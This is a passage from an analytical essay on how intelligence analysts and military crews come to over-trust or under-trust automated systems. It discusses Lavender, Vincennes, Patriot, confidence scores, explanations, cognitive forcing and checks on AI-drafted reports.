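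The officers said that the army checked a sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that about 90 per cent were connected to militant groups. It then allowed officers to use the list widely. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure that the person was a man. The people wrongly marked included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name or had been given a militant's old phone.

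The Israeli military denied this account. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently before a strike. In both accounts, the software combined information about individuals. They conflict over whether officers treated the result as a list of targets, and whether analysts really examined each target independently. The first account relies on anonymous officers and the second on a military defending its own conduct, and no independent body has published an inspection of the system.

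If the 10 per cent error rate is right and applies to all 37,000 people, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700. If the rate came from a sample of 300, the plausible range would be roughly 2,400 to 5,000. The rate counts only people Lavender wrongly marked, not militants it missed. It also depends on whom the army counted as a militant. One of Abraham's sources complained that the data used to train the program had included civil defence workers, and a check that used the same loose definition would have counted them as correctly marked.

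By Abraham's account, commanders had seen the error rate and accepted it, so an officer who approved targets in 20 seconds was doing what the army allowed, even though such speed looks like extreme automation bias. Time pressure does not fully explain the short reviews either. Ten minutes might still be too little for a decision to kill somebody, but spending that long on each of 37,000 people would take about 770 eight-hour shifts, which 30 officers could work in under a month.

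Later reporting focuses more on the commanders' rules. The New York Times investigation *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters* (Kingsley, Odenheimer and colleagues, 2024) found that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike on a wide range of military targets, including ordinary fighters. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its conduct was lawful. Abraham's sources had described similar limits of 15 or 20 civilians for a junior militant.

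At a 10 per cent error rate, ten strikes would hit one wrongly identified person on average. With a limit of 20 bystander deaths per strike, the same ten strikes could kill up to 200 bystanders without breaking the rules, though the true average was presumably lower. A perfect version of Lavender would have prevented only the misidentifications. If these accounts are accurate, command policy best explains the death toll, and the software contributed mainly by supplying enough names for the policy to operate at that scale.

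### An airliner and a fighter-bomber

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, then the US Navy's most advanced combat system, which tracked aircraft by radar and displayed them on screens. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and sending a military identification signal used by Iranian F-14 fighters.

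The navy's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988) compared these reports with the ship's recordings, which showed an aircraft that had climbed continuously since take-off and was sending a civilian signal. Aegis had worked as designed. According to the inquiry, stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major part. The crew were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the captain had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and firing. Once somebody had called the aircraft an F-14, the crew seem to have interpreted later information to fit that identification.

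The correct data was hard to use, however, because the large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude. Crew members had to read it as a number on a smaller display and compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The crew probably picked up the military signal from a different aircraft at the airport, because an operator had left his equipment pointed at the runway after the airliner took off. The crew would have done better to rely on the machine more. Time pressure and expectation therefore explain the shootdown better than bad data or over-trust, though the design of the displays was partly to blame.

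American Patriot missile batteries made nearly the opposite mistake in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, one shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. An American F-16 later fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to it, without killing anyone. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

The British Ministry of Defence's report on the first shootdown, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Patriot system had displayed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, flying towards the battery. The aircraft's speed and descent matched criteria that covered many such missiles around the world and were too broad for the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's own identification equipment had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether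 to fire, and their training had concentrated on recognising threats, with little on spotting false alarms.

In the United States, the Defense Science Board's *Patriot System Performance* (2005) found that the batteries' procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. This suited the heavy missile attacks the designers expected. In Iraq, however, the Patriots faced nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. The crews did trust the system too much, as the army had trained them to, but bad classification rules and command policy explain the shootdowns at least as well as any weakness in the operators.

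Telling crews to trust the display might have saved the airliner, but the opposite advice might have saved the Tornado. An accurate display is also of little use if nobody acts on it. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* describes the navy's investigation of the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which shot down an American jet after its strike group had misidentified a friendly aircraft as an anti-ship missile. A legal officer noticed that the supposed missile was now marked as friendly, and someone on the radio asked the ship to stop shooting, but the battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

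### Why known failures can't give an error rate

These cases show that serious errors can get past trained people and formal procedures. The error rate can't be calculated from them, because each case lacks the number of errors, the number of opportunities for error, or both.

| Case | What is known | What a rate would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese ship | One false report, and one source's mention of others | How many reports analysts wrote with chatbots, and how many were wrong |
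| Minab | One school on a list of more than 1,000 targets | How many other entries were wrong |
| Lavender | About 10 per cent of a sample wrongly marked, according to officers | The militants it missed, and an independent check of the sample |
| Vincennes | One airliner shot down | How often crews under attack identified aircraft correctly |
| Patriot | Two aircraft shot down during about 41,000 sorties | How many flights came within a battery's reach |

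Dividing one false report by the number of prompts entered in GenAI.mil would not give a meaningful error rate. More than 1.3 million people had used the system within about five months of its launch and had entered tens of millions of prompts, according to TechRadar. However, most of those prompts probably had nothing to do with intelligence, and nobody knows whether the analyst used that system.

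The number of known errors also depends on who notices and discloses them. Suppose analysts write 1,000 reports with a chatbot. The press would learn of one error if 1 per cent of the reports were wrong and one error in ten reached it, or if 10 per cent were wrong and one in 100 did. Successes are just as hard to count, because an agency is unlikely to announce that a program correctly identified a secret shipment.

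Known cases overrepresent false alarms because missed threats are especially unlikely to come to light. The chatbot's false alarm about the ship mobilised aircraft and armed personnel, so someone had a strong reason to check it. If the chatbot had wrongly described a real nuclear shipment as machine parts, the ship would have sailed on and the report would have gone into a file.

Even for Patriot, which has the best figures, the error rate depends on what is counted. Two friendly aircraft were lost in about 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500. But the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles and those two aircraft, so 18 per cent of their engagements were against friendly aircraft. A pilot planning a month of flights might care most about the first figure, but an operator with a missile symbol on the screen and a minute to decide needs something closer to the second.

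## What helps analysts rely on machines appropriately?

The simplest remedy for misplaced trust is to tell operators how often the machine is wrong, for example how often a missile symbol turns out to be a friendly aircraft. This takes almost no effort once somebody has measured the error rate. The Israeli radar analysts, who knew what share of an aid's marks were real targets, adjusted how readily they accepted the marks. But the rate has to come from the kind of search the analyst is doing, because the same program's flags can be right nine times in ten at a launch site and one time in six elsewhere.

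A confidence score for each output can help an analyst find the wrong ones, which a program's overall accuracy rate cannot do, even when that rate is correct. Suppose a program labels 100 clips and gets 20 wrong, and the analyst has time to check 30. If she picks 30 at random, she will find six errors on average and miss 14. If 17 of the errors are among the 30 clips with the lowest scores, she can check those instead and miss only three.

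That is a large gain for no extra time, but the program gave high confidence scores to the three remaining errors, so the analyst will never find them if she checks only low scores. And if the scores are unrelated to accuracy, she will again find only six errors while believing that she has found nearly all of them.

### A program that asks for help

Good confidence scores are hard to produce. An image-recognition program usually gives each possible label a probability, and designers often display the highest probability as the program's confidence, but this can be high even when the label is wrong. In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) at HRL Laboratories in California instead trained a second program to predict whether the first one's label was correct.

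Sixteen of the laboratory's engineers and scientists, all with experience of AI, went through 50 photographs of everyday things, such as ships and cats, with each of the two kinds of score. In both cases, the program labelled 80 per cent of the photographs correctly and indicated whether it needed help. The participant then had five seconds to decide whether to take over. The results for the first eight participants were as follows.

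| Average per 50 photographs | Ordinary confidence score | Learned self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Program errors left uncorrected | 4.75 | 2.37 |
| Unnecessary takeovers | 9.37 | 4.1 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

Reported trust was 34 per cent higher with the learned scores. It was 52 per cent higher in a second round with the other eight people, and the paper summarises the two as an improvement of about 40 per cent. The rise in trust matters less than the fact that people took over in the right places more often, since the program was equally accurate with both kinds of score. The program made ten errors in each set, so people must have typed about 15 labels with the ordinary scores and 12 with the learned ones, yet they left half as many errors with the learned scores.

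The photographs were clear and showed one object each, so a person could probably have labelled nearly all of them correctly without the program. The experiment is therefore good evidence that better scores save effort, but not that a person working with a program can be more accurate than a person alone. Participants also saw the program's label and score after every photograph and could judge at a glance whether the program was right, which an analyst with a doubtful translation can't do.

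The program also adapted to its human partner. In the first round, it asked for help less readily after the partner ignored a request and more readily after the partner took over unasked. In the second, it used a prediction of the partner's trust. It adapted in these ways with both kinds of score, so the experiment shows the value of better scores but not of tracking trust. Warmsley and colleagues acknowledge that no known method guarantees accurate self-assessment, especially in new situations. For example, the program may be wrong about a launcher under an unfamiliar camouflage net and still report high confidence.

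### Reasons on the screen

An explanation is meant to help the analyst decide whether an output is right. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested this for the US Army Research Laboratory in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while a program called RoboLeader suggested route changes, some of them wrong.

In the first experiment, participants had information about their current route but not about the suggested one. Seeing the program's reasons made them less complacent. But when the display added details that made the situation ambiguous, they became more complacent and performed worse, and their trust matched the program's ability less well. In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and seeing the reasons made little difference to their complacency.

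People who have the facts about both routes may be able to compare them without the program's account. If so, an analyst would gain more from the original recording than from a paragraph explaining the program's choice of translation. Research on charts that show which factors influenced a prediction is consistent with this. Jesus and colleagues (2021) found that fraud analysts were less accurate with such explanations than with the raw data alone. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations without improving the team's results. The Sandia document reviewers also fit this pattern, since they accepted wrong "unclassified" verdicts even when the incriminating terms were highlighted.

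Language models can now turn those charts into fluent prose. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) report that this raised simulated users' confidence without improving their accuracy on any of five tasks, and made it harder for them to notice when a prediction was unreliable. The simulated users were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which made 2,730 judgements about forecasts of a household's electricity use.

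The first of the five tasks is weak evidence even about language models. The models had to classify a forecast's error as small, medium, large or very large. They were right 42 per cent of the time with the data alone and 39 per cent with an explanation added. But 29 of the 60 forecasts had a medium error, so always answering "medium" would have been right 48 per cent of the time. A reader who does worse than that has not understood the data, so the results are little evidence of whether an explanation helps a reader who has. Adding the explanation in this task also did not raise confidence significantly above its level with the data alone. The study is a good reason to run the same tests on people, but it should not be used to decide what analysts see.

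### Making people stop and think

Cognitive forcing requires users to do something, such as answer a question, wait or give a reason, before they can accept a machine's output. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that such steps reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people disliked the designs that worked best.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared two forcing steps in an online experiment with 214 civilians in Britain and the United States. Each person reviewed five AI-written texts, such as a news summary and meeting minutes, together with the AI's plan for each. Three of the plans contained a planted error that carried through into the text.

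One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". Ghosh and colleagues then read everyone's written feedback to see who had noticed the errors.

People who looked for assumptions over-relied on the AI least, and people who imagined a failed step over-relied on it most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. The experiment is therefore evidence that looking for assumptions works better than imagining a failed step, but only weak evidence that either is better than a "Proceed" button. Doing both did not help further, though people rated the combination more helpful than either step alone.

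A second analysis, which allowed for differences between people and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. It ranked the assumptions group last for accuracy, with less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback. The paper describes this as consistent with the raw scores, but those scores ranked the same group first. Two other results also seem reversed. People appear more accurate on the tasks with planted errors, where their raw scores were lower, and open-minded thinkers appear less accurate than others.

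All three results would make sense if the analysis had accidentally predicted mistakes instead of accuracy. In that case, the assumptions step clearly beat the control, and the evidence for forcing is stronger than claimed in the paper. One weaker result, a slight advantage for people who enjoy hard thinking, would then look odd. A quick check of how the analysis coded right and wrong answers would settle the question.

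The added effort seems modest. Overall workload did not differ significantly between the four groups, though one interviewee complained that the failed-step question interrupted their thinking. But participants reviewed only five documents in an hour, and an analyst who has to name an assumption for each of 444 reports may soon start clicking the first option on the list. In this experiment, GPT-4o generated both the plans and the list, so an omission in a plan could easily have been repeated in the question.

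### Answering first

A stricter form of cognitive forcing hides the machine's answer until the analyst has recorded her own. She listens to a call, writes down that the speaker probably means rockets, and only then sees the program's reading. This keeps the program from influencing her first judgement. It also creates a record of every disagreement, how often she changed her mind, and whether she was right to change it.

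One of the designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested had people answer before they saw any advice. The experiment with West Point cadets had every participant do this, so it can't show whether answering first helped. The cadets held on to wrong first answers more readily than they gave up right ones. This suggests a possible drawback of answering first, since people who have committed to an answer may defend it against a better one.

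The larger drawback is time. An analyst who answers before seeing the program's answer has to do the whole job herself, so the program saves her no time. This is impossible with a filter, because she cannot judge 10,000 reports before seeing which ones the program would pass. A quicker version would hide the program's answer for only a sample of items. If she handles 60 items a day and an unaided judgement takes five minutes longer, judging six of them unaided adds half an hour. Over a month of 20 working days, she would have 120 comparisons between her judgement and the program's, enough to notice if they had begun to agree suspiciously often.

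IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, has a programme called REASON (Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online) that aims to build software that comments on a report after an analyst has drafted it. The comments are meant to suggest evidence she has missed and point out strengths and weaknesses in her reasoning, and she decides what to do about them.

Having a language model comment on an analyst's draft is more promising than asking it for a key judgement, because the analyst has already reached a conclusion before seeing the software's output. A bad machine-written draft may give the analyst the wrong answer, which is worse than the few minutes lost to a bad comment. However, the programme's aims are not evidence that the comments improve reports. A convincing test would give comments to half of a group of analysts and have graders score all the final reports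 without knowing who had received them. It should include some wrong comments, to see whether they lead analysts to weaken sound arguments.

### Structured questions

Intelligence agencies used structured analytic techniques to discipline analysts' thinking long before they had language models. These techniques break a judgement into set steps. In the best known, the analysis of competing hypotheses, the analyst lists several explanations and marks which evidence is inconsistent with each. In principle, a fluent summary of one explanation is less likely to mislead an analyst who has listed the alternatives.

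The US Air Force tested the Method for Defining Analytical Questions (MDAQ), a technique that its ISR specialists had designed. The user repeatedly picks out a clue and links it to a person, place or event before giving an answer. In scaffolding, the rival technique, the user defines the problem, proposes solutions and justifies one. Both tests used civilian participants from Mechanical Turk, a short mystery story and no AI.

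MDAQ did not help people reach the right answer in the first test. In *Evaluating the Efficacy of Structured Analytic Techniques (SATs) as a Support System*, Nelson, Maresca and colleagues (2023) compared MDAQ, Scaffolding and no technique, with 25 people in each group. Six people solved the mystery with MDAQ, the same number as with no technique, while 15 solved it with Scaffolding. MDAQ took about 21 minutes, compared with 15 for Scaffolding and 11 for no technique. Only five MDAQ users repeated its steps four times, as the designers had hoped. Four of them solved the mystery, but they may simply have been trying harder.

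For the second test in *Can Structured Analytic Techniques Enhance Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance (ISR) Assessments*, Nelson, Maresca and Schlessman (2024) also varied how participants received the story. Half of the 150 participants got it all at once, and the others got it in five parts and answered after each one.

| | Whole story: correct | Time | Five parts: correct | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
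| No technique | 16% | 14.5 min | 40% | 21.5 min |
| Scaffolding | 24% | 19.5 min | 28% | 29 min |
| MDAQ | 28% | 30 min | 68% | 36.5 min |

MDAQ did best in the second test, but only when the story came in parts. People using it gave 17 correct answers, compared with 10 for people with no technique. That difference is barely significant, and would not be significant after correcting for the 15 comparisons in the paper. Scaffolding, which did best in the first test, fell from 60 per cent to 24 per cent with the whole story. Each test used only one story, and the ranking changed so much between them that the story may matter more than the technique.

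The extra time also explains much of the gain in accuracy. When the story came in parts, MDAQ users and people with no technique both spent about 54 minutes per correct answer. This doesn't count against using MDAQ for an important question, where the analyst needs that answer to be right and can't make up for a mistake by answering two other questions. For a night's routine reports, though, the technique improves accuracy only in proportion to the extra time it takes. The most accurate group rated its confidence at 3 out of 5, while two groups that were right only 28 per cent of the time rated theirs at 3.7.

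Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 working intelligence analysts to use a structured technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses, or not. Those trained in the technique did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate. An agency that wants to use a structured technique to guard against machine error should first show that the technique improves judgement without a machine.

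### Links to the source and samples of the discard pile

Provenance links let a reader click on a sentence and see where it came from. In the valley example, clicking on "the truck carried rockets" would open the informant's report at the line about the driver's cousin. If the links traced the information further back, they could also show that the police report, the embassy report and the news story all originated with one man.

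The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* proposes recording more than an analyst's sources. It argues that the alternatives she considered and the biases she weighed are usually lost when she finishes a document, and that AI tools could keep them in a searchable log. A colleague could then see, for example, that she had considered drainpipes and why she had rejected them. The article is an opinion piece and doesn't test the proposal. The idea is sensible, but a language model can also make up rejected alternatives that nobody considered.

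None of the experiments described so far tests whether provenance links improve an analyst's conclusions. The links can help only if somebody opens them, and opening 25 at two minutes each takes 50 minutes. A program could count sources more quickly, but the police and the embassy may each record the informant under a different code name to protect him, and the program would then count him twice. A useful experiment would show analysts the same three reports with and without a visible common origin and compare their estimates of how likely it is that the rockets moved.

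Links don't help analysts find a report that the filter dropped. Somebody has to check the discarded reports, and a random sample turns up very few that matter. In the earlier example, four of the 9,556 reports the filter discards each day are dropped wrongly. An analyst who read 100 discarded reports at random every day for 30 shifts would spend about 54 hours and have a 71 per cent chance of finding at least one that mattered.

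If an analyst samples 3,000 of the reports the filter rejected and finds none that are relevant, the filter is unlikely to be dropping more than about ten relevant reports a day. Lawyers who use software to sort documents for a lawsuit take the same kind of sample, called an elusion test, to estimate how much the software has missed. The test estimates the filter's misses well enough, but it rarely finds the report that would have changed the analyst's mind.

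She could find more by reading the reports that the filter narrowly rejected. If two of the four lost reports are among the 500 nearest the cut-off, reading 100 of those a day would find one every two or three days. But a report that uses a new code word for rockets may score far below the cut-off, so some of the sample should still be random. A third check is to feed the filter reports that analysts already know are important and count how many it passes. This takes minutes, but it only tests the filter on reports somebody has already found. As with provenance links, none of the experiments covered here measures whether this sampling improves judgements.

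### Standards written for people

American analysts already work to Intelligence Community Directive 203, which lists nine standards for analytic writing. Among other things, analysts must describe the quality of their sources, express uncertainty properly, separate information from assumptions and judgements, and consider alternatives. The directive also assigns probability ranges to words. "Probably" means a likelihood of 55 to 80 per cent, so it would suit the 64 per cent estimate from two independent reports about the rockets. The 31 per cent estimate from one source counted correctly would be "unlikely".

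These standards are just as relevant when a program writes the text, but some are harder to apply. In a report for Harvard's Belfer Center on whether AI can meet them, McMahon (2024) singles out the separation of information from judgement and the analysis of alternatives.

Separating reported information from analysts' judgements assumes that every statement is one or the other. If a program infers that the truck in the video is the informant's truck, the claim comes from neither a source nor an analyst, but it may look like reported information in a finished draft. A third label, for what software inferred, would solve this if analysts applied it consistently. The rule on describing sources and methods could also cover the tool's name and known error rates.

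A draft can comply with the rule on alternatives even if no one has thought seriously about them. A language model asked for an alternative will write a paragraph about drainpipes in seconds. A program that checks drafts against the standards, like the CIA's planned AI coworkers, could catch a missing source reference or a "probably" with no stated basis, but it could not tell from the text whether anyone had seriously considered the drainpipe explanation. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, published in *Studies in Intelligence*, similarly treats how intelligence was produced as something to evaluate alongside its accuracy.

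SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024) found that some analytic managers had banned generative AI or restricted it to narrow uses such as summarising documents. A ban prevents the software's errors but also stops analysts from using it to catch other errors. Allowing only summaries still carries risk, because the omission of a detail about the source, such as "heard from a cousin", is among the hardest errors for a reader to notice. Managers would do better to base restrictions on how easily an analyst can check the output than on how modest the task seems.

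Martin's article of September 2026 treats intelligence as work that policymakers delegate. If an analyst then passes part of that work to a program, the policymaker depends on a second delegation that she may not know about. The officers who received the false report on the Chinese ship's cargo may have been in this position. A single line on the report stating which parts a program produced would let readers ask for the originals before sending aircraft, but no experiment here tests whether they would do so or just get used to the line.

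Rules also need people to apply them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in December 2023 that the Pentagon had not fully defined or identified its civilian AI workforce. It published a report on the department's responsible-AI staffing on 14 October 2026. Such staff write policy and test systems before use, which is different work from checking a night's reports, so a unit with a well-tested program could still have nobody free to open the original reports.

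### Who gets the saved time?

Fast software may turn human approval into a formality, but it also saves time that an agency can use for checking. The Cipher Brief's proposal for a log assumes that AI will relieve the pressure of volume enough for analysts to carry out and record every step.

Both arguments can be right, depending on how many reports the agency wants. Suppose an analyst needs four hours to write a report by hand and one hour to properly check a draft that a program produces in seconds.

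| Reports in an eight-hour shift | Time for each | What the analyst can do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 hours | Check the draft and spend three hours looking for more evidence |
| 8 | 1 hour | Check the draft properly |
| 24 | 20 minutes | Do a third of a proper check |

An agency could quadruple its output without giving up any checks. Beyond that, each additional report takes checking time from the others. Commanders and managers, not the program, decide where the agency stops. Intelligence officials described pressure for speed to CNN, which suggests that some managers are asking for more.

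Time saved by automation also has to be available for checking before the decision is made. If an agency saves four hours on a morning summary, somebody can use that time to check the summary before the commander reads it. A Patriot crew with a minute to identify an aircraft has little time to check anything, so most of the checking for such fast decisions has to happen in advance. For example, somebody could use time saved earlier to narrow the rules by which the system recognises a missile.

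An agency could test whether its reviews have become a formality by planting a known error in an occasional draft and counting how many the reviewers catch. It would remove any they miss before the report goes out. If reviewers catch 18 out of 20, they are probably using the time saved by automation to check the drafts properly. If they catch two, the agency should produce fewer reports or stop describing them as reviewed.
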